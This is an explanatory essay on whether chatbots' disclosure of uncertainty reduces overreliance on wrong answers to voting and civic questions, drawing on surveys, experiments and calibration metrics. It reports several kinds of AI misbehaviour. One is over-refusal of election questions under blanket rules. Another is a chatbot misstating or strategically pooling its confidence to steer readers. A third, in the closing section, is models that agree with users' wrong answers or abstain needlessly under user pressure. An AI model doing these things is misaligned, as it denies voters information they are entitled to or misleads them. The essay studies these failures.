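# Does disclosing model uncertainty reduce overreliance on AI answers without suppressing useful civic information?

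## What overreliance, uncertainty disclosure and useful civic information mean

AI chatbots answer factual questions in fluent prose, and some of their answers are wrong. Uncertainty disclosure is any signal to the user of how likely an answer is to be wrong, such as a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", a percentage, a label or highlighting over the doubtful words. Its main purpose is to reduce overreliance, which means accepting or acting on a wrong AI answer. It can also put people off correct answers. This matters for civic information, the facts people need to take part in public life, such as how to vote, who is standing for election, what a policy does and whether a political claim is true.

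Many Americans now come across AI answers. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 49% said they use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. Some 24% use them daily, and 42% use them to search for information. Even more, 60%, read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% were unsure whether they do. Pew's list of chatbot uses did not include voting questions, but according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), people already ask ChatGPT how to register, where to vote and what deadlines apply. It is less clear how many do so, though de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) note in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, that only a small proportion of voters knowingly turn to chatbots for political and election information.

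### One question, four replies

Suppose a Virginian asks a chatbot on October 15, 2026 for the last day to register for the November 3 general election. Deadlines differ by state. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission lists 30 days before the election for Texas and election day itself for Vermont. In neighbouring North Carolina, the deadline was October 9, according to the State Board of Elections' *Voter Registration Deadline*.

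Virginia's rule is also new. Registrars used to close the registration records 21 days before a general election. Since July 1, 2025, they have closed them only 10 days before, as the Virginia Department of Elections' *2025 Changes to Virginia's Election Laws* (2025) explains. The right answer is therefore October 23, the date given in the department's *Upcoming Elections* (2026). After that date, people can still register in person through Election Day and vote with a provisional ballot, which officials count once they confirm that the voter is eligible. A chatbot using the old rule would give a date around October 12, three days before the voter asked.

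Fortune (2024) reported that four of five chatbots wrongly told testers that Nevada cuts off voter registration weeks before Election Day. The state has allowed voters to register on Election Day since 2019.

The chatbot can reply to the Virginian in four ways.

| Reply | If the model has the date right | If the model has the date wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer: the date alone | The voter registers in time | The voter thinks the deadline has passed and gives up |
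| Hedged answer: "I think it's this date, but the rule changed recently, so check" | The voter spends a few minutes checking, or drops a good answer | The voter has a reason to check and may find the real date |
| Answer with a static disclaimer: the date, then "AI can make mistakes" | The voter registers in time, unless the warning puts them off | The voter gives up, unless the warning prompts a check |
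| No answer | The voter loses a right answer and has to look elsewhere | The voter escapes a wrong answer and has to look elsewhere |

A hedge is an answer that the model gives but qualifies. If a chatbot hedges more often on wrong dates than on right ones, its hedges help voters decide which dates to check. If it hedges on everything, its hedges work like a static disclaimer, a warning that is the same for every answer. Strictly, such a warning is not uncertainty disclosure, because it doesn't distinguish bad answers from good ones. It can still help if it gets people to check and checking exposes the error.

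Research on political messages also uses "disclosure" for other notices. Identity disclosure means telling people that they are dealing with an AI or AI-generated content. Intent disclosure means telling them what the AI has been instructed to do, for example to change their mind. Neither indicates whether a particular answer is wrong.

### Counting reliance

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects or ignores it |
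|---|---|---|
| **AI answer is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI answer is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong answers that users accept, and the underreliance rate is the share of right answers that they reject. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) draws the same definitions from a review of 22 experiments. Appropriate reliance covers both rows of the table and improves only if the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers widens.

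Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that overreliance is an action, whereas trust is a state of mind, and one can occur without the other. A voter may distrust a chatbot and still follow its answer because they face a deadline that night. A survey in which people report less trust after seeing a warning is therefore weak evidence that they would act on fewer wrong answers.

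A warning can reduce overreliance without changing appropriate reliance. Suppose 100 voters get a right answer and another 100 get a wrong one. Without a warning, 70 accept the right answer and 50 accept the wrong one. With a warning, 50 accept the right answer and 30 accept the wrong one. Overreliance falls from 50% to 30%, but underreliance rises from 30% to 50%. The gap between the two acceptance rates stays at 20 points, and 120 voters correctly accept or reject their answer in both cases. People have become warier of all answers and no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. If acceptance of wrong answers had fallen to 30 while acceptance of right ones stayed at 70, the gap would have doubled.

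Signal detection theory, a method from psychology for studying how people pick out signals from noise, keeps these two changes separate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses it to divide reliance into the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and a general lean towards accepting or rejecting. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the standard formula for that ability to people checking AI-assisted work:

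d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

Here H is the share of wrong answers that people catch, F is the share of right answers that they reject, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. In the example, the warning raises H from 0.5 to 0.7 and F from 0.3 to 0.5. d′ stays at 0.52, so only the lean has changed.

Not every measure in the literature behaves so well. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, an experiment with 400 people, divide the acceptance rate for good advice by the acceptance rate for bad advice and call the result the appropriate reliance ratio. A value of 1 means that people follow the advice equally often whether or not it is correct. In the example above the ratio climbs from 1.4 to 1.67, although the gap and d′ have not changed. A rise in the ratio therefore means little without the two rates beside it. (The experiment's own headline was that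 interventions reduced overreliance but mostly failed to improve appropriate reliance. The review by Raees and Papangelis is similarly mixed: seven studies with a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five with a negative one and six with no explicit effect.)

How often the AI is right also matters. Bo and colleagues gave good and bad advice equally often, which works for comparing rates but doesn't represent a chatbot that is usually correct. Suppose 1,000 voters use a chatbot that is right nine times in ten, and the warning has the same effect as before. It would stop 20 people from accepting a wrong answer and 180 from accepting a right one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

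Experiments also differ in what they count as reliance. The simplest measure is agreement between the user's final answer and the AI's, but that includes people who would have given the same answer unaided. Many researchers therefore have participants answer once alone and again after seeing the AI's advice. They then report the switch fraction, which is how often people drop their own answer for the AI's, or the weight of advice, which is how far a numerical estimate moves towards the AI's (0 for no movement, 1 for full adoption). Bo and colleagues count only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

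These methods fit a voter's situation only loosely. The Virginia voter in our example probably has no first answer to switch from. Bo and colleagues also left out factual questions that a person either knows the answer to or doesn't, because they wanted tasks that people could reason through. A registration deadline is that kind of factual question. A voter can't work out the October 23 date by reasoning, so they need either a signal from the chatbot or another source to check. Chatbot replies also have several parts, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people may adopt one claim in a reply and ignore the next, which an accept-or-reject score doesn't capture.

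### Calibration and discrimination

Disclosure can help only if the model's confidence is informative about its errors. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is often measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 50% is no better than guessing.

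Imagine three chatbots that each answer the same ten questions and get eight right.

| Chatbot | Stated confidence | Calibrated? | Discrimination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all ten answers | Yes | 50% |
| B | 95% on the eight right answers, 90% on the two wrong ones | No | 100% |
| C | 100% on five answers, all right; 60% on five answers, three of them right | Yes | 81% |

Chatbot A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same 80%, so its score works like a static disclaimer and doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Chatbot B is badly overconfident, since its 90% answers are all wrong. A user who learned to distrust anything below 95% would catch every error, but most users have no way of learning that. A voter could use Chatbot C straight away by relying on the five answers at 100% and looking up the rest.

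### Hedging, abstaining and refusing

*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a model may decline to answer. Abstention is declining because the model cannot answer reliably, due to problems such as missing evidence, a false premise or an underspecified question. Refusal is declining because answering would be unsafe, and it can happen even when the model is able to answer. Companies' rules can extend refusal beyond dangerous requests to whole topics, such as elections.

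"I can't find Virginia's current deadline" is an abstention, while "I can't help with questions about elections" is a refusal. The two look similar to a user, and some studies call both "refusal". But a voter can learn from an abstention that the deadline may be hard to pin down, and learns nothing about it from a refusal under a blanket rule, because the reply would be the same whether or not the model had the right date. Declining a question that the model could have answered correctly and harmlessly is over-refusal. Withholding a registration deadline that the state publishes on its own website is a clear example.

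Either kind of non-answer harms the voter less if it includes a referral to an official source, such as the state election website.

### When a correct answer is still not useful

"October 23" is a correct answer to a question about Virginia's voter registration deadline, but it is close to useless to a Virginian who reads it on October 25, because it leaves out the one thing they need to know, that they can still register in person. A study that scored only correctness would give that answer full marks. Studies therefore need to measure usefulness separately, by checking whether the answer is correct and complete, whether the person can act on it, and whether it leads to an official source.

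De la Fuente and colleagues consider how useful civic information is to voters when they grade chatbots' answers. A reply loses the top grade if its core is correct but a voter who followed it could still have a ballot rejected, miss a deadline, or be turned away at the polls. The same lower grade covers replies that are "ambiguous, hedging, or incomplete", so a reply that hedges carefully can get the same grade as one that carelessly omits information. We therefore can't tell from the totals whether hedging harmed voters.

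Their scheme also counts a reply as inaccurate if it omits a qualification and presents a conditional outcome as automatic. Stating a rule's conditions is different from disclosing uncertainty about the rule. "After October 23 you will have to use a provisional ballot" is a condition in Virginia's rules that a model can state with full confidence, while "I'm not certain the deadline is October 23" expresses the model's uncertainty. De la Fuente and colleagues want developers to have models express uncertainty where a rule is conditional, has changed recently or varies by place. The Virginia deadline meets at least the last two criteria.

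States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries, treats referral to election offices as the most important measure of usefulness to voters, because the office that publishes a deadline also administers it, so changes appear there first, and a link can help even when the model gets a fact wrong. Replies can do well on accuracy but much worse on referral. In early 2026, States United found no verifiable factual errors in the replies it collected, yet ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in only 39.4% of its replies.

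Referring voters to an official source can also mislead them. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's Virginia page, updated on September 9, 2026, gave a 14-day registration deadline for special elections. That fits the old law, under which registrars closed the records 13 days before most such elections. The Code of Virginia's *Closing registration records before elections* now sets 10 days. A voter whom a chatbot sent to the federal page could have come away with the wrong date.

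## Theory: when stating uncertainty helps a reader decide

A voter who has read a chatbot's answer can act on it, check it against another source or ignore it. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be right, how much harm a wrong answer would do and how much effort checking takes. Disclosing uncertainty addresses only the first of these, and it helps only if it leads the voter to a better choice than they would have made without it.

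### Acting, checking and ignoring

Let acting on a right answer be worth 1 and ignoring an answer be worth 0. Acting on a wrong answer costs L. Checking costs c and always yields the right answer. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the three choices are worth, on average:

- Acting: p − (1 − p)L, which equals p(1 + L) − L
- Checking: 1 − c
- Ignoring: 0

Acting beats ignoring when p(1 + L) − L > 0, that is, when p > L/(1 + L). Checking beats acting when 1 − c > p(1 + L) − L, that is, when p < 1 − c/(1 + L). Checking beats ignoring when c < 1.

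If L = 4 and c = 0.5, a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, and checking uses up half the value of a right answer. The thresholds are then 80% and 90%. A voter should act on answers that are more than 90% likely to be right and check the rest. The 80% threshold matters only if they can't check, perhaps because the election office is closed. They should then act on answers that are more than 80% likely to be right and ignore the rest.

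Both thresholds depend on the stakes. L is large where someone who misses the deadline can't vote, and smaller in Virginia, where they can still register in person. At L = 1 the voter should act on any answer with more than a 75% chance of being right, but at L = 20 they should check any answer below about 98%. If an answer has a 92% chance of being right, the first voter should therefore act on it and the second should check it. A percentage lets each of them apply their own threshold, whereas a chatbot that flags doubtful answers has to use one threshold for everybody.

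### A hundred answers

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 voters and gets 88 answers right. It flags 20 answers as doubtful, including 9 of the 12 wrong ones. A flagged answer is 55% likely to be right (11 of 20), and an unflagged one is 96% likely (77 of 80). The totals below use L = 4 and c = 0.5.

| What the voters do | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Act on every answer | 88 − 12 × 4 | 40 |
| Discard 30% of answers at random after a blanket warning, act on the rest | 0.7 × 40 | 28 |
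| Check every answer | 100 × 0.5 | 50 |
| Act on the unflagged answers; the chatbot withholds the flagged ones | 77 − 3 × 4 | 65 |
| Act on the unflagged answers and check the flagged ones | 65 + 20 × 0.5 | 75 |

The blanket warning reduces overreliance, since voters act on about 8 wrong answers instead of 12. But they also disregard 26 right answers and end up worse off than with no warning. The same warning would raise the total from 40 to 50 if it made everyone check.

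Checking only flagged answers beats checking everything because it saves 80 checks, worth 40 in total, and lets through 3 errors, for a total loss of 15. If checks are easy enough (c below about 0.19) or errors are harmful enough (L above about 12), voters do best to check every answer. A registration deadline may well be such a case, because checking it can take a minute on the state's website and an error can keep someone from voting.

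### When withholding beats flagging

The total is 75 if everyone checks the flagged answers. If only a share q of voters check them and the rest act on them unchecked, the total is 40 + 35q. If the rest ignore them instead, it is 65 + 10q.

| Share who check flagged answers | Total if the others act on them | Total if the others ignore them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 65 |
| 50% | 57.5 | 70 |
| 75% | 66.25 | 72.5 |
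| 100% | 75 | 75 |

Withholding the flagged answers gives 65, so it beats flagging if fewer than about 71% of voters check and the rest act on the flagged answers anyway. If the rest ignore those answers, flagging is never worse than withholding. The experiments on labels and disclaimers bear on whether people do check.

A chatbot can also withhold an answer and add a referral. If the share q of voters follows the link, the total is again 65 + 10q. Flagging can do better in this example only if showing the doubtful answer makes people more likely to check or makes checking easier. It might, since confirming a date is quicker than finding one.

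Withholding answers is harder to justify when the stakes are lower. Acting on all 20 flagged answers is worth 11 − 9L, which is positive when L is below about 1.2. For a low-stakes question, such as roughly how many seats a council has, it is better for a chatbot to flag a doubtful answer than to withhold it, even if nobody checks it.

### Selective answering

C. K. Chow set out the best rule for withholding doubtful answers in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. Suppose a right answer carries no penalty, an error carries a penalty of 1, and withholding an answer carries a penalty of d. The system should then answer only if its probability of being right is above 1 − d. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of d = 0.2, where the system answers only if that probability is above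 80%.

This is the same 80% threshold as in the voter's choice between acting and ignoring. With L = 4, compared with acting on a right answer, a voter loses 1 by getting no answer and 5 by acting on a wrong one. Dividing the first loss by the second gives d = 0.2. If the voter can check the answer instead, the first loss is only 0.5, so d falls to 0.1 and the threshold rises to 90%.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, explains that the penalty for withholding an answer, d, has to be larger than the penalty for a right answer and smaller than the penalty for an error. If d were as large as the penalty for an error, the system should always answer. A company that treats every wrong election answer as a scandal but sees no harm in withholding one has set d to zero, and its chatbot would answer only when certain.

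Chow's rule only requires a system to determine whether its probability of being correct is above or below a threshold. At d = 0.2 the threshold is 80%, so the system answers at both 88% and 96%. Checking against a threshold is easier than estimating a reliable probability for every answer, but a single threshold works only for people who share the same d.

To compare systems without choosing a value for d, researchers look at the whole range of thresholds. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named this the risk-coverage trade-off, in which a system gives up some coverage for higher accuracy. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) applies it to language models that abstain from judging scientific claims. For a confidence threshold τ:

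- Coverage = answers with confidence of at least τ ÷ all questions
- Selective risk = wrong answers with confidence of at least τ ÷ answers with confidence of at least τ

Raising τ step by step traces a curve, and a lower curve is better. In the example above, the chatbot has a risk of 12% at full coverage. If it withholds the 20 flagged answers, coverage drops to 80% and risk to 3.75%. Withholding 20 answers at random would leave the risk at 12%, while a chatbot that ranked its answers perfectly could bring it to zero by withholding just the 12 wrong ones. So the benefit comes entirely from discrimination. (The curve leaves out what happens to people who get no answer. The 11 right answers that the chatbot withheld appear in it only as lost coverage.)

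*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows how much this matters when the reader makes the final decision. In the study, 210 people in the UK judged recorded moves from a puzzle game in which an AI picks a piece from its human partner's description. In the three conditions below, people couldn't see the piece but could read the AI's precise description of it. The third condition was part of a secondary, exploratory comparison.

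| Hedges added to the description | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 57% | 22 points |
| On about half of the wrong moves, chosen by the researchers | 74% | 36% | 37 points |
| Wherever the model's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

Both hedged conditions used the same wording, but one based its hedges on the researchers' knowledge of which moves were wrong, and the other on the model's uncertainty, which was no better than chance at spotting errors on these moves. The hedges based on the model's uncertainty reduced overreliance a little and increased underreliance a lot, so people would have been better off without them. Participants only reported what they would do next, and the AI had chosen the right piece 36% of the time, so the exact rates wouldn't carry over to a chatbot that is usually right about elections.

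### Why calibration may not be enough

So far the reader has known only what the chatbot tells them. Calibrated confidence is then enough for a good decision, because the reader can compare the stated figure with their own threshold. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that calibrated confidence is not always enough when readers also have their own views.

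The argument starts from the modest assumption that a rational person who acts on a claim at given levels of their own confidence and the AI's would also act if either level were higher. The theorem is that there are infinitely many situations in which the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is informative, yet nobody who decides in this way can make the best decisions.

Suppose a chatbot rates each of 200 claims about voting rules as either 60% or 80% likely to be true. Readers have a hunch about each claim before they see the rating, and they can't check whether it is true.

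| | Chatbot says 60% | Chatbot says 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Reader is unsure | 15 of 50 claims true (30%) | 48 of 50 true (96%) |
| Reader is fairly sure it's true | 45 of 50 true (90%) | 32 of 50 true (64%) |
| All readers | 60 of 100 true | 80 of 100 true |

The chatbot is perfectly calibrated. The readers' hunches are also informative, because 77% of the claims they felt fairly sure about are true, compared with 63% of the others. With L = 4, readers should act only on claims that are at least 80% likely to be true, those in the top right and bottom left cells, which would earn them 65. But a fairly sure reader who acts when the chatbot says 60% will naturally also act when it says 80%, and lose heavily in the bottom right cell. If readers act more readily as confidence rises, the best total they can reach is 25.

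This pattern could arise if the chatbot and the confident readers had all learned the same outdated rule. They would then agree most strongly where they were all wrong. The chatbot could still be calibrated, because its 80% only has to be correct on average across all readers.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the missing property human-alignment. It means that when the AI's confidence, the user's confidence or both go up, the claim never becomes less likely to be true. If that holds, some sensible way of deciding is also the best one. A developer can achieve human-alignment by calibrating the AI separately for each level of user confidence, so that claims given 80% confidence are true 80% of the time for unsure and confident users alike. But a chatbot would have to find out how confident the user is before it answers.

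Evidence from real decisions tentatively supports this. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans, who dated paintings, spotted sarcasm, recognised cities and guessed incomes with an AI's help. People leaned further towards the AI's prediction when its confidence was higher, whatever they had thought beforehand. They did better with the AI than alone on all four tasks, but beat the AI only at recognising cities, the task with the fewest violations of alignment. On paintings, the AI's help raised their discrimination score from 72.7% to 82.0%, while the AI scored 86.7% by itself. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show that alignment caused the better result.

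A follow-up, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), addressed this by varying alignment within one task. About 100 people in each of four groups guessed the colour of a card drawn from a partly visible pile, and the degree of alignment affected how well they did. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment can also make the best way of deciding quicker to learn.

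The theorem matters more for civic questions on which people have firm views. People often have such views on whether a politician's claim is true, so even a well-calibrated chatbot could mislead them about it. Most have no firm view on their registration deadline, so a calibrated confidence figure would serve them well.

### How people combine AI confidence with their own judgement

Ibrahim and colleagues describe a framework in which people's reliance on a model depends on how likely they think it is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right, and what is at stake. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measured how the first two factors combine in fact-checking, a task similar to a voter's when judging a political claim.

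The method rests on one curve, V(x), the share of claims that people classify correctly when an AI tells them the claim has a probability x of being true. Someone who always followed the AI would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If V(x) is lower than that, people would do better to follow the AI, and if it is higher, their own judgment is improving on the AI's.

Whether to disclose exact figures also depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose half of a chatbot's claims are 90% likely to be true and the other half are 50% likely. The chatbot could state those figures or say 70% for every claim. Exact figures are better if people's average accuracy at 90% and 50% is higher than their accuracy at 70%, which happens when the curve bends upwards. The curve could bend downwards if high confidence made people stop looking for evidence.

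In the first stage of the experiment, in July 2024, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements from Wikipedia, about two thirds of them true. For each statement, they saw a calibrated probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, then among the best models, and a link to a Google search. They earned 35 cents for each correct judgement, plus a chance at $20 that rose with their accuracy. They classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, and would have got 73.3% by copying the AI.

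That near-tie combines two opposite results. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they did well to use their own judgement. But when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it. The curve bent upwards, so it was best to show people the exact figures.

In September 2024 the researchers tested several policies on another 2,000 people.

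| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide without the AI's assessment | 68.9% |
| People decide with the exact probability | 72.3% |
| People decide with one of three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its assessment | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest with its assessment | 74.9% |

Three confidence levels worked as well as exact percentages, which is encouraging for simple labels, although participants saw the levels as numbers, not as words or colours. A chatbot can't readily use the two best policies, because voters always make the final decision about what to believe. The comparison also had no condition in which people saw only "true" or "false", so it shows that an AI assessment with its confidence stated is better than no assessment, but not how much stating the confidence adds.

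Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people lost accuracy when the AI was confident mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much, rather than because they trusted the AI too little. Of the statements that people called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their underuse of the AI would have added only 0.1. Better disclosure of the AI's uncertainty can do little about readers' overconfidence in their own judgement. The researchers had earlier found the reverse among radiologists, who gave the AI too little weight, so the result may not hold for experts such as election officials.

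An August 2026 update estimated how people would do with a much better model. GPT-5.6 Sol with web search classified 86.4% of the statements correctly. People who saw its probabilities and decided for themselves would classify only 83.0% correctly, assuming they responded to each percentage as people did in 2024. As models improve, underreliance could therefore come to cause more errors than overreliance, at least on neutral facts like these.

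People can also make the opposite mistake of counting the same evidence twice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, model people who treat an AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know, even when both rest on shared evidence. Suppose a voter has read on a website that the deadline has passed, and thinks the site is right 80% of the time. A chatbot that is also right 80% of the time agrees. If the voter started from even odds and the two sources were independent, their agreement would make the odds 16 to 1, or 94%, which is above the 90% threshold for acting. But if the chatbot took its answer from the same website, the probability would still be 80%, and the voter should check. The voter could notice the shared source if the chatbot named it, but not from a confidence figure alone.

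### The implied truth effect

Flagging some answers as uncertain can also change how people read the others. They may assume that someone has verified the answers without a flag. Researchers who study warning labels on news call this the implied truth effect.

Voters are right to trust an answer more when it has no flag. In the example of 100 answers, an unflagged answer is 96% likely to be right, compared with 88% for all answers. But voters go wrong if they treat 96% as certainty when a lot is at stake, or if the flags are worse at finding errors than voters think.

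Suppose the chatbot still flags 20 answers, but only 3 of the 12 errors are among them. Voters who check the flagged answers and act on the rest now get a total of 45. This is better than the 40 they would have got by acting on every answer. But careful voters, who would have got 50 by checking every answer, are worse off because the flags led them to stop checking the other 80. They would gain only if the flagged answers included more than 4 of the 12 errors.

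The fact-checking experiment offers some indirect support. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put the probability at 50%. Compared with people who saw no AI assessment, their use of outside sources fell by 11 percentage points when the AI put the probability above 75%, but by only 3 points when it was between 25% and 75%. However, they were responding to a high number on the screen, and a missing flag may have a weaker effect. Putting in less effort did little harm to the quality of people's own judgements, except on statements that the AI was confident were false.

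A chatbot could reduce the risk of readers misreading unmarked answers by putting a confidence level on every answer, including the ones it hasn't been able to assess.

### When the source wants to persuade

All of this assumes that the chatbot reports its confidence honestly. A source that wants people to act on its answers, or to believe a particular claim, has reasons to misreport its confidence. It can overstate its confidence to push a reader above the threshold for acting. It can also hedge on a well-established fact that it wants the reader to ignore. If L = 4 and the reader has no way to check, lowering the stated probability from 95% to 75% is enough to move the reader below the threshold.

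Such a source doesn't have to give false figures. If the owner of the earlier chatbot, with its 80 unflagged answers and 20 flagged ones, wants voters to act on as many answers as possible, the owner could remove the flags from 14 of the 20 doubtful answers, chosen at random. The unflagged group would then have 94 answers, of which about 85 are right. The chatbot could truthfully say that these answers are 90% likely to be right, and voters would act on all of them. Yet their total would fall from 75 to about 50, which is what they would have got by checking everything. The stated confidence would still be calibrated, but it would have lost most of its value because the owner had mixed doubtful answers with sound ones.

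Agarwal and colleagues find a similar incentive in their data. A designer who wanted people to agree with the AI, rather than to be accurate, would do best to hide the percentages and give one of just two signals, in effect "true" or "false", with no sign of doubt.

A well-meaning designer might also exaggerate the AI's confidence, because people in the experiment paid too little attention to confident AI assessments. The researchers calculated the effect of having the AI report 100% whenever its real figure was 75% or more, and 0% whenever it was 32% or less. Accuracy would be 74.7% if people took these figures at face value, compared with 73.5% with honest ones. Once people learned to discount the exaggerated figures, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, because those figures carry less information.

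How long that takes depends on feedback. Participants in the experiment saw the correct answer after every statement, so they could have noticed that "100%" claims were often false. Voters rarely get such feedback. Someone turned away at the polls finds out that the chatbot was wrong, but someone who believes a false claim about a candidate's record may never find out. A chatbot that overstates its confidence on such claims could keep their trust for years.

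## Tests of models: whether they know when they are likely to be wrong

A chatbot can disclose its uncertainty only as well as it can estimate it. In the experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, the model's own uncertainty predicted its wrong moves no better than chance. Other models and methods do better, but how much better depends heavily on how researchers measure performance.

### Getting an estimate

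A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so a developer can calculate how probable the answer was. If a model gives "October" a probability of 0.9 and then "23" a probability of 0.6, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Longer answers get lower products because they have more tokens, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead, which here is √0.54, or about 0.73. Both measures depend on the wording as well as the fact, because a model that might write "October 23" or "the 23rd of October" splits its probability between them, although both are right.

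Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three tries it gave three different wrong dates. Any one of them would have looked plausible, but their disagreement shows that the model was guessing. This method takes several times as much computing, and it misses errors that a model repeats consistently. For example, a model that has learned Virginia's old registration rule may give the same wrong date every time.

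The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, in words or as a percentage. This works with any chatbot, and the reader can see the result directly. But the model generates the percentage the same way as the rest of its text, and it may not match how often the model is right. Developers can train a model to make the two match, but they need a way to score its confidence.

### Scoring the estimate

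Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the mismatch across them:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b. The Brier score needs no bins. It takes the stated probability p of each answer and its outcome y (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and averages the squared difference:

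Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Zero is the best value on both. The three chatbots from the earlier example, which each got eight of ten answers right, score as follows.

| Chatbot | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all ten answers | 0 | 0.160 |
| B | 95% on the eight right answers, 90% on the two wrong ones | 0.22 | 0.164 |
| C | 100% on five answers, all right; 60% on five answers, three of them right | 0 | 0.120 |

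The Brier score distinguishes Chatbot A from Chatbot C, but ECE doesn't, even though only C helps a voter decide which answers to check. Chatbot B's confidence levels perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, yet it comes last on both measures, so researchers usually report a discrimination score as well. ECE also depends on how answers are grouped into bins. If one bin held both the 90% and the 95% answers, B's ECE would drop to 0.14.

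The Brier score also rewards honest statements of confidence. If an answer has a true probability t of being right and the model states p, the expected penalty is (p − t)² + t(1 − t), which is lowest when p = t. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses this in training. The model receives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty on its stated confidence, so its expected reward is t² − (p − t)². A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence and only 0.20 if it states 100%. If training rewarded only right answers, its expected reward would be 0.60 whatever confidence it stated, with no penalty for overstating it.

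### Confidence changes with the prompt

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept models' answers fixed and changed only how they measured confidence. They gave five small open models questions from four standard datasets and asked for a best guess and the probability that it was right. They then measured the token probability of the same guess after different prompts.

Token probability had an average discrimination score of 57% when measured after a bare question, not much better than chance, and 76% when measured after the prompt that had produced the guess. Stated confidence scored 70%, better than the first and worse than the second. The measure with the higher score changed with the prompt in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, counting only differences larger than statistical noise.

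Stated confidence was also poorly calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.43, a typical gap of 43 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. When the researchers supplied answers for the models to rate, the ratings barely differed between right answers and plausible wrong ones, and they depended on how a right answer was written. Kim and Kang also cite earlier findings that stated confidence changes with the wording of the request and the response scale. A developer who tests a confidence figure under one prompt therefore can't assume it will hold under another. The five models were far smaller than those behind popular chatbots, but token probability also shifted with the prompt in models up to ten times the size of these five.

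### Pressure from users, and help from search

What a user says can change whether a model abstains. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, collected wrong answers that four open models had given without sources. They then gave each model passages to read and a message in which the user claimed to be sure of the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it.

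When the passages were on topic but didn't contain the answer, abstaining was appropriate, and this message raised abstention by 41 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss and 21 points for Alibaba's Qwen3.5. But the message also lowered accuracy when the passages did contain the answer. The accuracy of gpt-oss fell from 95% to 82%, and the model abstained more often (8%) than it agreed with the user (5%). Nvidia's Nemotron hardly ever abstained. It gave the user's wrong answer 49% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 73% to 40%.

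So a voter who insists on an outdated deadline might get agreement from one chatbot and a needless "I can't confirm that" from another, even if both have the right page in front of them. (Some of the extra abstentions may be a response to the request for confirmation, not to the user's certainty, because the message contained both.)

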